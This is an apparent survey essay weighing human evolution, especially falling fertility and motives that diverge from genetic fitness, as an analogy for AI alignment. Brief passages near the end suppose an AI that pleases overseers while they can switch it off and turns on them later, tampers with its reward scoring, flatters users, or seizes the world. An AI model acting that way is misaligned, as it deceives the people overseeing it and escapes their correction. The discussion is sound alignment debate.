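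Some field evidence also counts against group selection. In a commentary published with the article by Richerson and colleagues, the anthropologist Shakti Lamba describes games played for real money in villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of rural India. Players showed little tendency to copy cooperative behaviour. Cooperation also varied substantially between Korwa villages, partly because of their size and the age of their inhabitants. Differences between peoples, such as those Henrich and colleagues measured across 15 populations, might therefore reflect local circumstances more than lasting norms. Games among adults cannot show what the players learned as children, but Lamba's results weaken the argument that groups keep distinct norms long enough to compete through them.

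In another commentary, Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Wrangham argue that self-interested people can create rules that benefit the group. They give the example of a Cheyenne man who took someone else's horse without asking. The military chiefs settled the quarrel, then banned the practice and threatened to whip anyone who refused to return a horse. This rule did not require competition between groups.

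But a rule can affect genes no matter how it arose. If people who repeatedly break it lose their lives, their allies or their chances of marriage, they will leave fewer descendants. Selection could therefore have made people more obedient or less violent even if Krasnow and Delton are right about cultural group selection.

### How far motives could keep up

Natural selection, the outer process in human evolution, continued after people began to accumulate knowledge. It changed their bodies and probably their motives too, since selection on hundreds of genes is unlikely to have left behaviour unaffected. This weakens the claim that the human mind has stayed the same since the Stone Age while technology advanced. For most of prehistory, new techniques appeared thousands of years apart, which gave selection time to respond to at least some of them.

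The same evidence shows why selection could not keep up with later cultural changes. If a motive changed as slowly as milk digestion did, an adjustment that began with the first states, about 5,000 years ago, would only be becoming common now. Modern contraception has existed for only a few generations. Even with a 1.7 per cent advantage, the largest that Evershed and colleagues estimate for Europe as a whole, a variant that began at 1 per cent of gene copies would reach only 1.05 per cent after three generations.

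A slow correction may also come too late to help. If Evershed and colleagues are right, the milk variant spread because of famine or disease, but it is now common in Britain, where it makes no measurable difference to how many children people have. A correction also wouldn't make people care about genetic fitness itself. In the norm model, selection produces people who care about their group's rules, and this too is an indirect motive that can work against their fitness when the rules change.

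Human history therefore supports a narrower claim than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. Motives could partly keep pace with abilities while abilities grew slowly, but they fell behind when culture began to change the world within a few generations.

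## What does falling fertility show about human motives?

Few things that natural selection acts on have changed as quickly as the number of children people have. Before 1800, women who lived through their childbearing years typically had four to seven children. Births fell as countries grew richer and fewer children died. Demographers call this change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of contraception draws on this history, in which people with more food, safety and medicine than any of their ancestors have raised fewer children.

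### How far and how fast births fell

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates continued throughout her childbearing years. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that the world average was about 2.25, compared with about five in the 1960s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and South Korea was at about 0.7. In most of Europe, fertility began to fall in the second half of the nineteenth century and kept falling until about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*.

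Later transitions have often been much quicker. Iran's fertility rate fell from about 6.5 in the early 1980s to about two in the early 2000s, in the countryside as well as the cities. The fall began a few years before the government revived its family-planning programme in 1989, though free contraceptives probably sped it up. The government has since tried to raise the birth rate, with little success. Many of the women who had two children were daughters of women who had six or seven. Genetic change cannot explain the fall, because twenty years is less than a human generation.

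Wealth and status have also stopped predicting large families. In many pre-industrial societies, richer men had more children. Liu and Lummaa (2013) recount that Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary accounts of human behaviour in 1986 by pointing out that high-status families in modern societies did not use their extra resources to have more children. If people wanted as many descendants as they could support, the rich should have the largest families.

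### Birth control before modern contraception

Yudkowsky counts contraception among the technologies that arrived in a late burst and broke the link between human behaviour and reproductive fitness. But births in Europe were falling long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. In France they began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before factories could make rubber condoms. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that withdrawal and other natural methods have been critical in many declines, and that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction. In sub-Saharan Africa, people who use modern contraceptives often have more children than people who don't, since contraceptives can be used to space births as well as to stop them.

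Withdrawal is evidence about motives because it takes self-control and means giving up some pleasure. If people had only ever wanted sex, and children had followed by accident, couples would have had no reason to practise it. They must have wanted fewer children, or something else that more children would have prevented. This wish existed before reliable contraception, which made it far easier to carry out and probably deepened the fall in births.

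Foragers limited births too. The demographer Nancy Howell studied the !Kung of the Kalahari in the late 1960s and found that women past childbearing had had fewer than five children on average, usually about four years apart. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that !Kung mothers carried their children for longer in areas with many predators, which delayed the next conception. This spacing need not be deliberate, because frequent breastfeeding suppresses ovulation. Anthropologists have also recorded foragers killing or abandoning newborns, especially twins, sick babies and those born too soon after a sibling. Some parents also let a child die by giving it less food and care than its siblings.

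Such restraint can increase the number of surviving children. If 40 per cent of children grow up in families of eight, and 70 per cent in families of five, the larger families raise about three adults on average and the smaller ones three and a half. Selection could therefore have favoured parents who adjusted the number of births to their circumstances. It is harder to explain why people limit births so strictly now that nearly every child survives.

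### Three explanations

Many economists and evolutionary anthropologists think that parents trade the number of their children against their children's "quality", meaning health, education and prospects. A couple with a fixed sum for education might put two children through university, or six through a few years of school. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why this trade-off has become steeper. Children no longer help to produce the family's food or income, and modern jobs require skills that take many years to learn. In the most ambitious version of this explanation, small families are still the best way to spread one's genes, because well-placed children eventually have more surviving descendants. If so, small families should have more descendants than large ones after a few generations, and parents with a moderate number of children should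 have the most.

Another explanation is that people's desires for sex, status and the welfare of the children they already have used to bring them more descendants, but conditions have changed and they no longer do. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people still strive for wealth and status, and have fewer children for the sake of both, although neither now decides whether a child survives. On his account, children from small families should be more successful, but small families should produce no more grandchildren or great-grandchildren than large ones.

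The remaining explanation is that people copy small families from one another. They learn what a normal family looks like from teachers, neighbours, colleagues and television characters as well as from their parents. If so, a woman's number of children should depend partly on the people around her, whatever her own schooling and income. Falling fertility should also spread most easily among people who share a language or religion, as historians found when they compared regions of Europe. Communities that limit contact with outsiders should resist it. Colleran gives the example of traditional Anabaptists, such as the Amish, who often have large families despite living in the United States.

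These explanations can all be partly true. Copying successful people is an evolved tendency, and if it now leads people to have far fewer children than they could raise, it has misfired too. Colleran points out that rival theories often make the same predictions about individuals. To tell them apart, researchers need to follow families for several generations, or compare similar people who live among different neighbours.

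### Did small families pay off later?

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed Swedish families long enough to look for a delayed benefit. They traced all registered descendants, up to the end of 2009, of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Hospital and census records gave the size and social position of the original group's childhood families. National registers supplied the descendants' school marks, incomes, marriages and children.

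Growing up in a small family was an advantage at school and at work. Children from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than children from families of seven or more, after adjustment for the family's social position. They were much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The educational benefit was largest in families that were already well off. Some of it lasted for three generations, but the number of children in the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in those children's own education and only 0.3 per cent in their grandchildren's.

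These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Since many of the youngest descendants had not finished having children by 2009, Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's long-term fitness by adding up a value for every living descendant:

estimated fitness = Σ (*r* × *v*)

Here *r* is the descendant's relatedness to the original person (1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild), and *v* is the number of further children the descendant could expect at 2009 birth and death rates. For example, a granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4.

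Members of the original group had 1.7 children on average. Estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, even at the largest family sizes, so people had far fewer children than would have maximised it. People who grew up in large families were slightly more likely to die young, but this did not cancel out the fitness benefit to their parents of having more children.

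A simple count of great-grandchildren would have been misleading. By 2009, people from high-status families had fewer great-grandchildren than people from low-status families with the same number of children, mostly because each generation of the high-status families had started having children later. Having children early produces more descendants by a given date, but if each generation is smaller than the last, it only makes the family line die out sooner.

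The results are strong evidence against the idea that small families were a long-term genetic strategy, at least in twentieth-century Sweden. Some theorists suggest that such a strategy works only in a famine or other disaster, when wealthy families survive and poor ones do not. Sweden had no such disaster in this period, so the data cannot rule out that possibility. But Colleran reports that modellers have found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which family lines with few, late births outlast those with many early ones. The Swedish estimate also leaves out nephews and nieces, whom childless people might help. To work as a genetic strategy, this help would have to lead those relatives to have more children, and higher status did little to increase the number of children that later descendants had.

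Kaplan's account fits these findings well. Parents with few children saw them succeed at school and earn a good income, as people have long wanted for their children. This success no longer brought more descendants. Status still had some connection with reproduction, since sons of high-status families were less likely to remain childless. Concern for one's children and the desire for status seem to have survived the transition. Whether their effects count as a failure of values depends on the standard used.

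### Educated neighbours in rural Poland

The Swedish registers cannot show why people came to think of two children as the right number. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) looked for the influence of neighbours in a farming area of Poland where the transition was still under way. Births in Poland as a whole began to fall around 1910, but women aged 45 or over in this area had had 3.8 children on average. Community averages ranged from 3.0 to 4.75.

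The researchers surveyed 1,995 women in 21 villages and one town, all within an area of about 30 square kilometres. The communities had nearly the same religious and ethnic make-up and similar levels of economic development, but their average level of education varied. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of a woman's own schooling with that of her neighbours' schooling.

A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had about 13 per cent fewer children. Women in communities whose average education was one standard deviation higher had 18 per cent fewer children, regardless of their own schooling. After adjustment for other differences, the predicted number of children was 3.25 in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

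The researchers found that most of the difference in fertility between communities came from women without a university-level education, who had fewer children where more of their neighbours had that level of education. If parents were only weighing the costs and benefits of educating their children, highly educated women should instead have responded most strongly to educated surroundings, where schooling was likely to bring greater rewards and competition was fiercer. The less educated women in these communities also had better-educated friends and relatives. About half of the people in women's networks lived outside their own community, so ideas about family size could easily pass from village to village.

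Colleran and Mace (2015), in *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use*, studied contraceptive use, again in 22 Polish communities with high fertility. They treated "artificial" contraceptives separately because these were more taboo than other methods. The distinction is useful because a couple can accept the idea of a small family while rejecting the most reliable way of having one.

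The Polish data did not support one theory of copying, suggested by some psychologists, that births fall because modern people spend less time with relatives, who tend to encourage them to have children. The networks of women in better-educated communities differed in how educated the contacts were, but they did not include a smaller share of relatives or a larger share of people of the women's own generation.

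The evidence for copying is good but indirect. The survey was carried out at a single point in time, so it could not show women changing their minds after talking to neighbours. The researchers controlled for wealth, farming, population density and involvement in the cash economy, but educated communities may also have had better schools, or jobs that were harder to combine with a large family. Colleran acknowledges in the later review that either culture or local conditions can often explain differences between groups. The two may also work together, because people learn from their neighbours what a child is supposed to cost. If every other child in the village has a private tutor, parents may conclude that they cannot afford a fourth child.

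### How a habit that costs children can spread

People who have small families have fewer children to whom they can pass on the habit. If children learned only from their parents, a preference for small families would gradually disappear. Boyd and Richerson (1976), in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, explained that it could persist because people can pass ideas to anyone, so a person may spread more of them by having fewer children and spending the time on teaching. They suggested celibate priesthoods as a possible example. They argued that selection would preserve the capacity for culture only if culture increased genetic fitness on average, but that particular customs could reduce fitness.

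In Boyd and Richerson's later version of this idea, role models gain influence by having fewer children. A simplified model shows when this works. Suppose people learn a share *A* of their ideas about family size from adults other than their parents and the rest from their parents. Adults with a small-family habit have a fraction *s* fewer children than others but are a fraction *t* more likely to become role models, perhaps because they have more time to become teachers or managers.

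Let *p* be the share of adults with the habit, and suppose that it is still very small. Among parents, weighted by how many children they have, the share is about *p*(1 − *s*). Among role models it is about *p*(1 + *t*). The share in the next generation is therefore approximately

*p*′ = (1 − *A*) × *p*(1 − *s*) + *A* × *p*(1 + *t*)

which simplifies to

*p*′ = *p* × [1 + *At* − (1 − *A*)*s*]

The habit spreads if the part in brackets is greater than 1, which requires

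*At* > (1 − *A*)*s*.

The left side is the gain from influencing other people's children, and the right side is the loss from having fewer of one's own. Suppose *A* is 0.3, *t* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.2. The gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.14, so the habit spreads even though it reduces fertility by a fifth.

But it spreads by only 1 per cent a generation, and would need more than 160 generations to rise from 1 per cent of adults to 5 per cent. It would never become the norm, either. As the habit becomes more common, the people who have it increasingly compete with one another to be role models. Without the assumption that the habit is rare, the equation becomes

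*p*′ = (1 − *A*) × *p*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *sp*) + *A* × *p*(1 + *t*)/(1 + *tp*)

and with the same numbers the habit stops spreading when 10 per cent of adults have it.

Schools and mass media make it much easier for the habit to spread because they increase the share of learning that comes from people other than parents. If *A* is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the gain is 0.30 and the loss only 0.08. The habit then grows by 22 per cent a generation at first and eventually spreads to the whole population. Even so, it takes 25 generations, or about 700 years, to rise from 1 per cent of adults to half. The condition therefore explains how a habit that leaves people with fewer children can spread at all, but not how a change could happen as fast as Iran's.

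Copying among people of the same age is the obvious candidate, since nobody has to wait for a new generation to grow up. Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, included it in a model of how people come to accept contraception. In their model, the chance that someone who has not inherited this acceptance from their parents picks it up from their peers is

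*α* = *hq*(1 + *γe*)[1 + *ψ*(2*q* − 1)]

where *q* is the share of people who already accept contraception, *e* is the share who are highly educated, and *h* is the basic strength of peer influence. The number *γ* measures how much education increases that influence, and *ψ* measures how strongly people follow the majority, which works against the idea until half of them accept it.

Suppose that *h* is 0.4, *γ* is 1 and *ψ* is 0.25, and that 10 per cent of people accept contraception. If nobody is highly educated, 3.2 per cent of the others take up the idea from their peers. If everybody is, 6.4 per cent do, which brings the total to nearly 16 per cent in a single generation. The model allows only one round of peer influence per generation, whereas real people can change their minds more than once in a lifetime. Denton and colleagues found that education can help an idea to spread despite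 conformity, even when the people who accept it have fewer children.

Sano and Takezawa (2025) raise a deeper objection. If learning from people other than one's parents tends to spread habits that reduce fertility, selection should have made children reluctant to do it. They simulated a population of 1,000 in which the tendency to learn from non-parents was inherited and could evolve. In most conditions, the share of learning from non-parents settled between about 10 and 50 per cent. At those levels, harmful habits did not spread unless people were more inclined to copy them than useful ones. In one case where people were twice as likely to copy a harmful habit, it reached 89 per cent of the population.

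This agrees with the condition above. If a habit gives its followers no extra influence, *t* is zero and the habit cannot spread, however much people learn from strangers. The simulation also suggests that extensive learning from strangers would not usually have evolved on its own. But children today do not choose how much time they spend with teachers. Compulsory schooling raised *A* within a few generations, far too quickly for selection to have adjusted how much attention children pay to adults outside the family.

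### Will selection bring large families back?

If the tendency to have large families passes from parents to children, it should become more common, because people who have it leave more children, and fertility should rise again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations had assumed that fertility in rich countries would settle around a steady level. Collins and Page instead modelled fertility as partly inherited, and concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected.

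The size of the effect depends on how closely children resemble their parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes, in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' numbers of children ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so if genes were the only reason for the resemblance, heritability (the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences) would be roughly twice the correlation. But parents also pass on religion, wealth and ideas about family life, so we can't tell from these correlations how much of the resemblance is genetic.

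Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how fast a trait will change:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

*R* is the change in the population's average in one generation, and *h*² is the heritability. *S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the population's average and the average among parents when each parent counts once for every child. Suppose that a liking for babies has a heritability of 0.2, and that parents weighted in this way are 0.1 standard deviations above average. The average then rises by 0.02 standard deviations a generation. At 28 years a generation, a rise of one standard deviation would take about 1,400 years.

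Selection on family size itself is much stronger. Among the older women in the Polish study, the average was 3.81 children and the standard deviation was 2.15. But large families contribute more children, so the average child came from a larger family than the average woman had:

3.81 + 2.15²/3.81 ≈ 5.02

The selection differential is the gap between these averages, about 1.2 children. With a heritability of 0.2, family size would rise by about a quarter of a child per generation. If nothing else changed and selection was equally strong there, a country with a fertility rate of 1.5 could return to 2.1 in two or three generations. This is why Collins and Page can expect a rebound soon enough to affect population forecasts, even though genetic evolution is usually slow.

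The main difficulty is that other things do change. Iran's fertility fell by about 4.5 births per woman in about twenty years, and selection at this rate would take about eighteen generations to reverse that. The link between parents' and children's family sizes may also weaken. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s. In other rich countries, it has mostly stayed stable or strengthened. The effects of genes on fertility may also change. A variant that makes conception easier might have added a child or two to a family in 1800, but it makes little difference to a couple who stop after two.

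In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist compared these forces using two models, which Colleran summarises. In the first, children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences about family size. The preference for small families spreads for a time, but the preference for large ones eventually replaces it. In the second, children often differ from their parents and new lifestyles keep appearing, so low fertility can last. Whenever selection begins to favour people who resist one cultural reason for having few children, another may appear. Neither model requires preferences to be genetic. The Amish population has doubled about every twenty years, mostly because Amish parents have many children and most of those children stay in the church. If more of them left and adopted their neighbours' habits, the growth would slow.

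A genetic rebound in fertility would also involve different motives from those that produced large families in the past. When sex usually led to children, selection could increase births by strengthening the desire for sex. Where contraception is reliable, people with large families are more often those who wanted them, so selection may strengthen the desire for children. It could also favour impulsiveness, religious commitment or indifference to other people's opinions, because any heritable trait that leads to more surviving children will spread.

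## By what standard have human values failed to generalise?

People who debate the human precedent often agree about the history but disagree about which standard to judge it by. Some judge humans by how far each person spreads their own genes, some by the number of humans, and some by whether people still pursue what natural selection led their ancestors to pursue. Humans look like a failure of natural selection by the first standard, because couples who could raise six children mostly stop at one or two. But they look like its greatest success by the second, since more people are alive than ever before.

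### The share of genes in the next generation

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether people try to spread their own genes as widely as they can. He imagines a stranger offering to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical calculation that does the same job better, such as leading the person to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If indifference to art might put off potential partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Somebody who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. In a harsher version, the stranger offers to kill the person and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as efficiently as possible, which a true fitness maximiser would gladly accept.

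People's answers to such offers prove less than they seem to. Martin Randall, replying to Soares, points out that saying yes would harm a person's fitness by alarming friends and partners. A secret fitness maximiser would therefore say no, and might sincerely mean it. If no answer could count against the idea that people maximise fitness, we have to look at what they do instead.

Sperm donation is the usual test. Sperm banks pay donors, but Steven Byrnes suggests in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that if men wanted offspring above all, they would pay the banks, perhaps with their life savings. A commenter on Shoshannah Tekofsky's essay *Some humans are fitness maximizers* adds that a real maximiser would fake whatever the banks required and donate under a dozen false identities. Tekofsky had argued that some people do plan their lives around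 the number and quality of their children, but she later marked the essay as deprecated.

The banks turn most applicants away, however, so the small number of donors understates men's interest. Thirup, Skytte and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor*, cite a study in which only 4 per cent of applicants became donors. They also interviewed 19 men whom a Danish bank had rejected. Nine gave passing on their genes as a primary motive, including a red-haired man who felt a duty to keep red hair from dying out. Some of the others liked the idea that a grown child might one day come looking for them, which differs from wanting as many copies of their genes as possible. Interviews with 19 men who had already applied also can't show how common the wish to pass on genes is among men in general. *Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* assumes that only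 15 per cent of men who knew donors were needed would be willing to donate, and that only 3 per cent would come forward for screening. If these figures are roughly right, most men never apply.

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) is a written debate between Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Evolution Solved Alignment*, and a forum user called TekhneMakre. Cannell argues that any workable brain would have to rely on indirect motives, because a brain running on 20 watts could not work out how each action would affect its genes. That explains why people eat because they are hungry, but not why they ignore sperm banks, since it is easy to see that donating could produce many children. Cannell also mentions men who have committed crimes to father more children through donation. TekhneMakre accepts that a few such people probably do maximise the spread of their genes, but nearly everyone else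 does not.

Soares hopes that this much is uncontroversial, but he also makes a separate, more contentious claim that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about fitness. He argues that two similar goals often lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues either to an extreme. Most parents would still love their children if the children could exchange their DNA for silicon, even though this would reduce the parents' genetic fitness to zero. One commenter on the post thinks this kind of argument proves too much. Two copies of the same person, one slightly fonder of coffee, would also have slightly different goals, but it is hard to believe either would ruin the world for the other. Whether a small difference matters depends on what the goals are and how much room pursuing one leaves for the other.

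### The number of humans

Cannell thinks Soares has criticised one detail of the design and ignored how successfully humans have copied their genes overall. He gives humans a score above 10,000 on this measure, where a typical great ape species scores 1. With about eight billion people alive, that implies a typical ape species has fewer than 800,000 animals, which is realistic. The comparison exaggerates human success because humans have destroyed much of the other apes' habitat, but the human population has also grown more than a thousandfold since farming began.

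By this standard, a failure of alignment would mean extinction or something close to it. Cannell argues that if intelligence commonly turned creatures against reproduction, we should find the remains of clever species that died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or city-building ancestors of the elephant, but we find none. A critic in the same discussion notes that intelligence may simply be very rare, or that the first species to acquire it may soon leave biology behind. Cannell also concedes that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if our own ancestors had failed. We therefore can't tell much about how often such a process goes wrong from our own survival and the lack of remains from other intelligent species.

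Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, uses an even broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024). She argues that natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever keeps existing, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. Humans may yet spread to other galaxies, so she thinks they could be doing "staggeringly well", even though they have few children and might destroy themselves.

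The main biological objection to both arguments is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to competing genes, even if the whole population shrinks. It does not favour large populations as such. In the discussion of Cannell's post, TekhneMakre illustrates this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but every copy of A makes all members reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than other members, but every copy of B makes all members reproduce slightly more.

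Suppose that 100 animals in a population of 1,000 carry gene A, that offspring inherit their parent's version, and that each animal would leave one surviving offspring on average if none carried A. Carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but every animal leaves 1 per cent fewer for each tenth of the population that carries A. The 900 non-carriers then leave 891 offspring and the 100 carriers leave about 104. The population falls to 995, but the carriers' share rises from 10 to 10.4 per cent. When every animal carries A, the population shrinks by 5.5 per cent a generation.

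The harm to the population does not slow the gene down. If *p* is the carriers' share, *s* their advantage and *W* the number of offspring an animal without the gene leaves, the ratio of carriers to others in the next generation is

*p*(1 + *s*)*W* / (1 − *p*)*W* = (1 + *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

*W* cancels out, so it makes no difference how small *W* becomes. For the same reason, gene B disappears even though it would have made the species more numerous. TekhneMakre adds that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to expand, but that this phase is short.

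Cannell replies that groups carrying genes like A tend to die out, which gives some protection against such genes. He also finds relative frequency an absurd measure of success, because a gene that reduced a species from a million members to ten while spreading to all of them would get a perfect score. That is a good reason not to admire the gene, but it does not change how selection works. TekhneMakre thinks selection between species contributed very little to the design of human brains compared with selection between genes within a species. If we define a search's goal as its most striking result after seeing that result, every search will count as having met its goal.

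Grace's broader standard also has this weakness. A commenter on her essay observes that a universe where all activity has stopped would persist extremely well. Another points out that the past does not determine how to extend the standard to new cases. Until now, selection has favoured only genes made of DNA. If people one day replaced their DNA with something else, we could say they had scored zero or done better than ever, and the historical record would not show which was right.

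A large population is also poor evidence about motives. Technology gives people power over food, disease and predators, and they would want that power for almost any purpose. TekhneMakre therefore discounts population growth that was a by-product of other goals, and looks at what people do once they have the power to choose. Likewise, an AI company would be wrong to take an AI's useful work as proof of good intentions.

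Cannell's optimism depends on power remaining divided. He argues that a population of imperfect individuals can do well because their oddities partly cancel out. He compares an AI that suddenly took over the world to a medieval person who gained control of it by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and acknowledges that this leaves a high risk of disaster. Even if humanity as a whole is a success, it may be unsafe to give one human, or one AI, unlimited power.

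### The traits that selection favoured

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, rejects the idea that evolution was aiming at fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* (2023), he argues that selection acts on particular traits, such as fur length or care for offspring, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours each one. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. One gene affects colour, and each moth has two copies of it, which may be light or dark. The breeder starts with 100 moths and breeds only those that look pale enough. Each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene.

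| Moth's gene copies | Number of moths | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The moths began with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so the light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The light version's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If the moths mate at random, the average fitness of all copies also rises, from 40 to about 41.9 in the next generation, because more of the moths are now pale enough to breed.

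The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to increase the moths' fitness. The numbers measure how strongly the breeding favoured pale moths. If the breeder's taste changed, the dark version would have the higher fitness, and average fitness would rise as the moths got darker. Something similar happened to wild moths in England, where factory soot gave dark moths better camouflage until the air became cleaner and pale ones returned. Sotala concludes that selecting "for fitness" means selecting for different things at different times.

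One critic replies that a breeder chooses a colour and fitness follows from that choice, whereas on soot-darkened trees a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction therefore have a better claim to be the constant target, on this view. A comment on Sotala's post makes a related point about animals that move from a cold climate to a warm one. We can say that selection first favoured long fur and then short fur, or that it always favoured growing long fur in the cold and short fur elsewhere. Some animals do adjust their coats this way.

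Changing criteria also occur in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The critic's example is AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go. A tactic might win games against weak opponents early in training, then stop earning rewards once the opponents learned to counter it. We would still say that the training rewarded winning. Sotala answers that evolution sometimes reverses what it selects for. Bacteria that make a poison and its antidote can wipe out their competitors. When all the survivors have the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that stop. The antidote then becomes wasteful too, and once it has disappeared, the poison is useful again. He compares this to rewarding a program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again.

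The critic has the stronger argument here. The traits that help bacteria reproduce may change, but the bacteria that spread at each stage are still the ones that reproduce most. A good move in Go also depends on the opponent, so changing traits don't set evolution apart from reinforcement learning. But Sotala's other point doesn't depend on this. Whatever we call the target, people still have the motives that selection gave them, including the desire for food, sex, status and children.

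Sotala argues that selection must have favoured wanting children and caring for them, not only a desire for sex, because infants die if nobody looks after them. He cites a survey in which all but 22 per cent of people had children or wanted them. In his view, people have always weighed children against other desires, and the evolved way of weighing them leads to small families among foragers and large ones among farmers. If so, today's low birth rates show an old mechanism responding to new conditions. This is plausible but hard to test, because such a flexible mechanism could explain both four children and one.

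Drives may have new effects even if they stay the same. For nearly all of history, nobody could eradicate a disease. Curiosity, altruism and fear of death eventually led people to eradicate smallpox, which required behaviour unlike anything in the past. The critic worries that an AI's behaviour could likewise change while its motives stay the same. It might please people for years because they can switch it off, then turn on them once they can't. Sotala replies that people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox and probably cheered it. He accepts that a motive may stop serving the purpose that explains its existence, but denies that human history gives strong reason to expect behaviour to become unrecognisable.

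### Which standard matters to an AI developer

Each standard has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Standard for humans | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Does each person try to maximise their share of genes? | Does the system try to maximise its reward? |
| Are there many humans? | Has the system done a lot of good so far? |
| Do the traits that selection favoured persist? | Do the traits that training favoured persist in new situations? |

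Developers seldom want a system to care about reward for its own sake, since it might then deceive the people who award it or tamper with the scoring. In the discussion of Cannell's post, Byrnes expects that for most reward signals a programmer could write, a system that explicitly wanted the reward would be undesirable. People feel much the same about someone who tries to maximise their genetic fitness. TekhneMakre names Genghis Khan as the best-known candidate, and takes our revulsion as a sign of what we really care about. Most people fail Soares's test, which shows that a learner need not adopt the criterion that shaped it, but this is not in itself the failure that developers fear.

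A record of good results matters more to developers, but it concerns the past, and they need to know what a system will do when it has more power. The persistence of traits is therefore the standard closest to what they need, but it is incomplete because training can instil the wrong trait. A chatbot that learned to flatter users would meet this standard if it kept flattering them everywhere, so its developers also need to know whether they instilled the trait they intended.

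For humans, the right standard depends on what selection could have instilled. Like Carlsmith, Pope rules out genetic fitness because early humans lacked the concept. James Payor objects that they did have related ideas, such as having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope replies that many people do value these things. Cannell similarly points to the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and to the old nobility's concern with bloodlines. People came to care about things that their ancestors could recognise and that usually accompanied reproductive success.

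Natural selection gave humans motives other than pursuing fitness, and those motives have mostly lasted, though with surprising results in new conditions. Humans therefore did not lose the goal of fitness as they became more capable, because they never had it. That history should worry developers whose training rewards something that only usually accompanies what they want. It gives them much less reason to expect that a value they had successfully instilled would disappear as a system became more capable.

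## How closely does gradient training resemble evolution building a brain?

The history of human motives is a warning to AI developers only if they are in roughly the position natural selection was in. *The Standard Analogy* presents this disagreement as an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The pessimist, like Yudkowsky, relies on human evolution as the only known precedent and thinks the differences between natural selection and gradient descent don't affect the lesson. The optimist answers that training a network on a task usually produces a network that does the task.

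Whether the differences matter depends on which part of human history one matches with which part of an AI project. There are at least four proposals for how to match them, and they lead to different expectations about values.

| Matching | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of the trained AI | What to expect of its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as gradient descent | The training algorithm | A human being | Odd drives that fit the training criterion only in familiar conditions |
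| Genome as code | The engineers who write the code and choose the rewards | An adult, after a lifetime of learning | Values that grow out of rewards and experience, sometimes in surprising ways |
| Separate training runs | Whoever sets up the learning process | A person raised in one particular environment | Different values from different data |
| Selective breeding | A breeder who checks each generation | A domesticated animal | Good behaviour wherever the breeder has checked, and uncertainty elsewhere |

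### Evolution as gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares use the first matching. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (Byrnes, 2021) breaks it into three claims. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn to do almost anything people can.) First, an outer algorithm searches for an inner one. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design, so the programmers don't know how the result works. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent even when the outer one isn't running. Humans meet the third condition because a person can work out the answer to a hard question without any further evolution.

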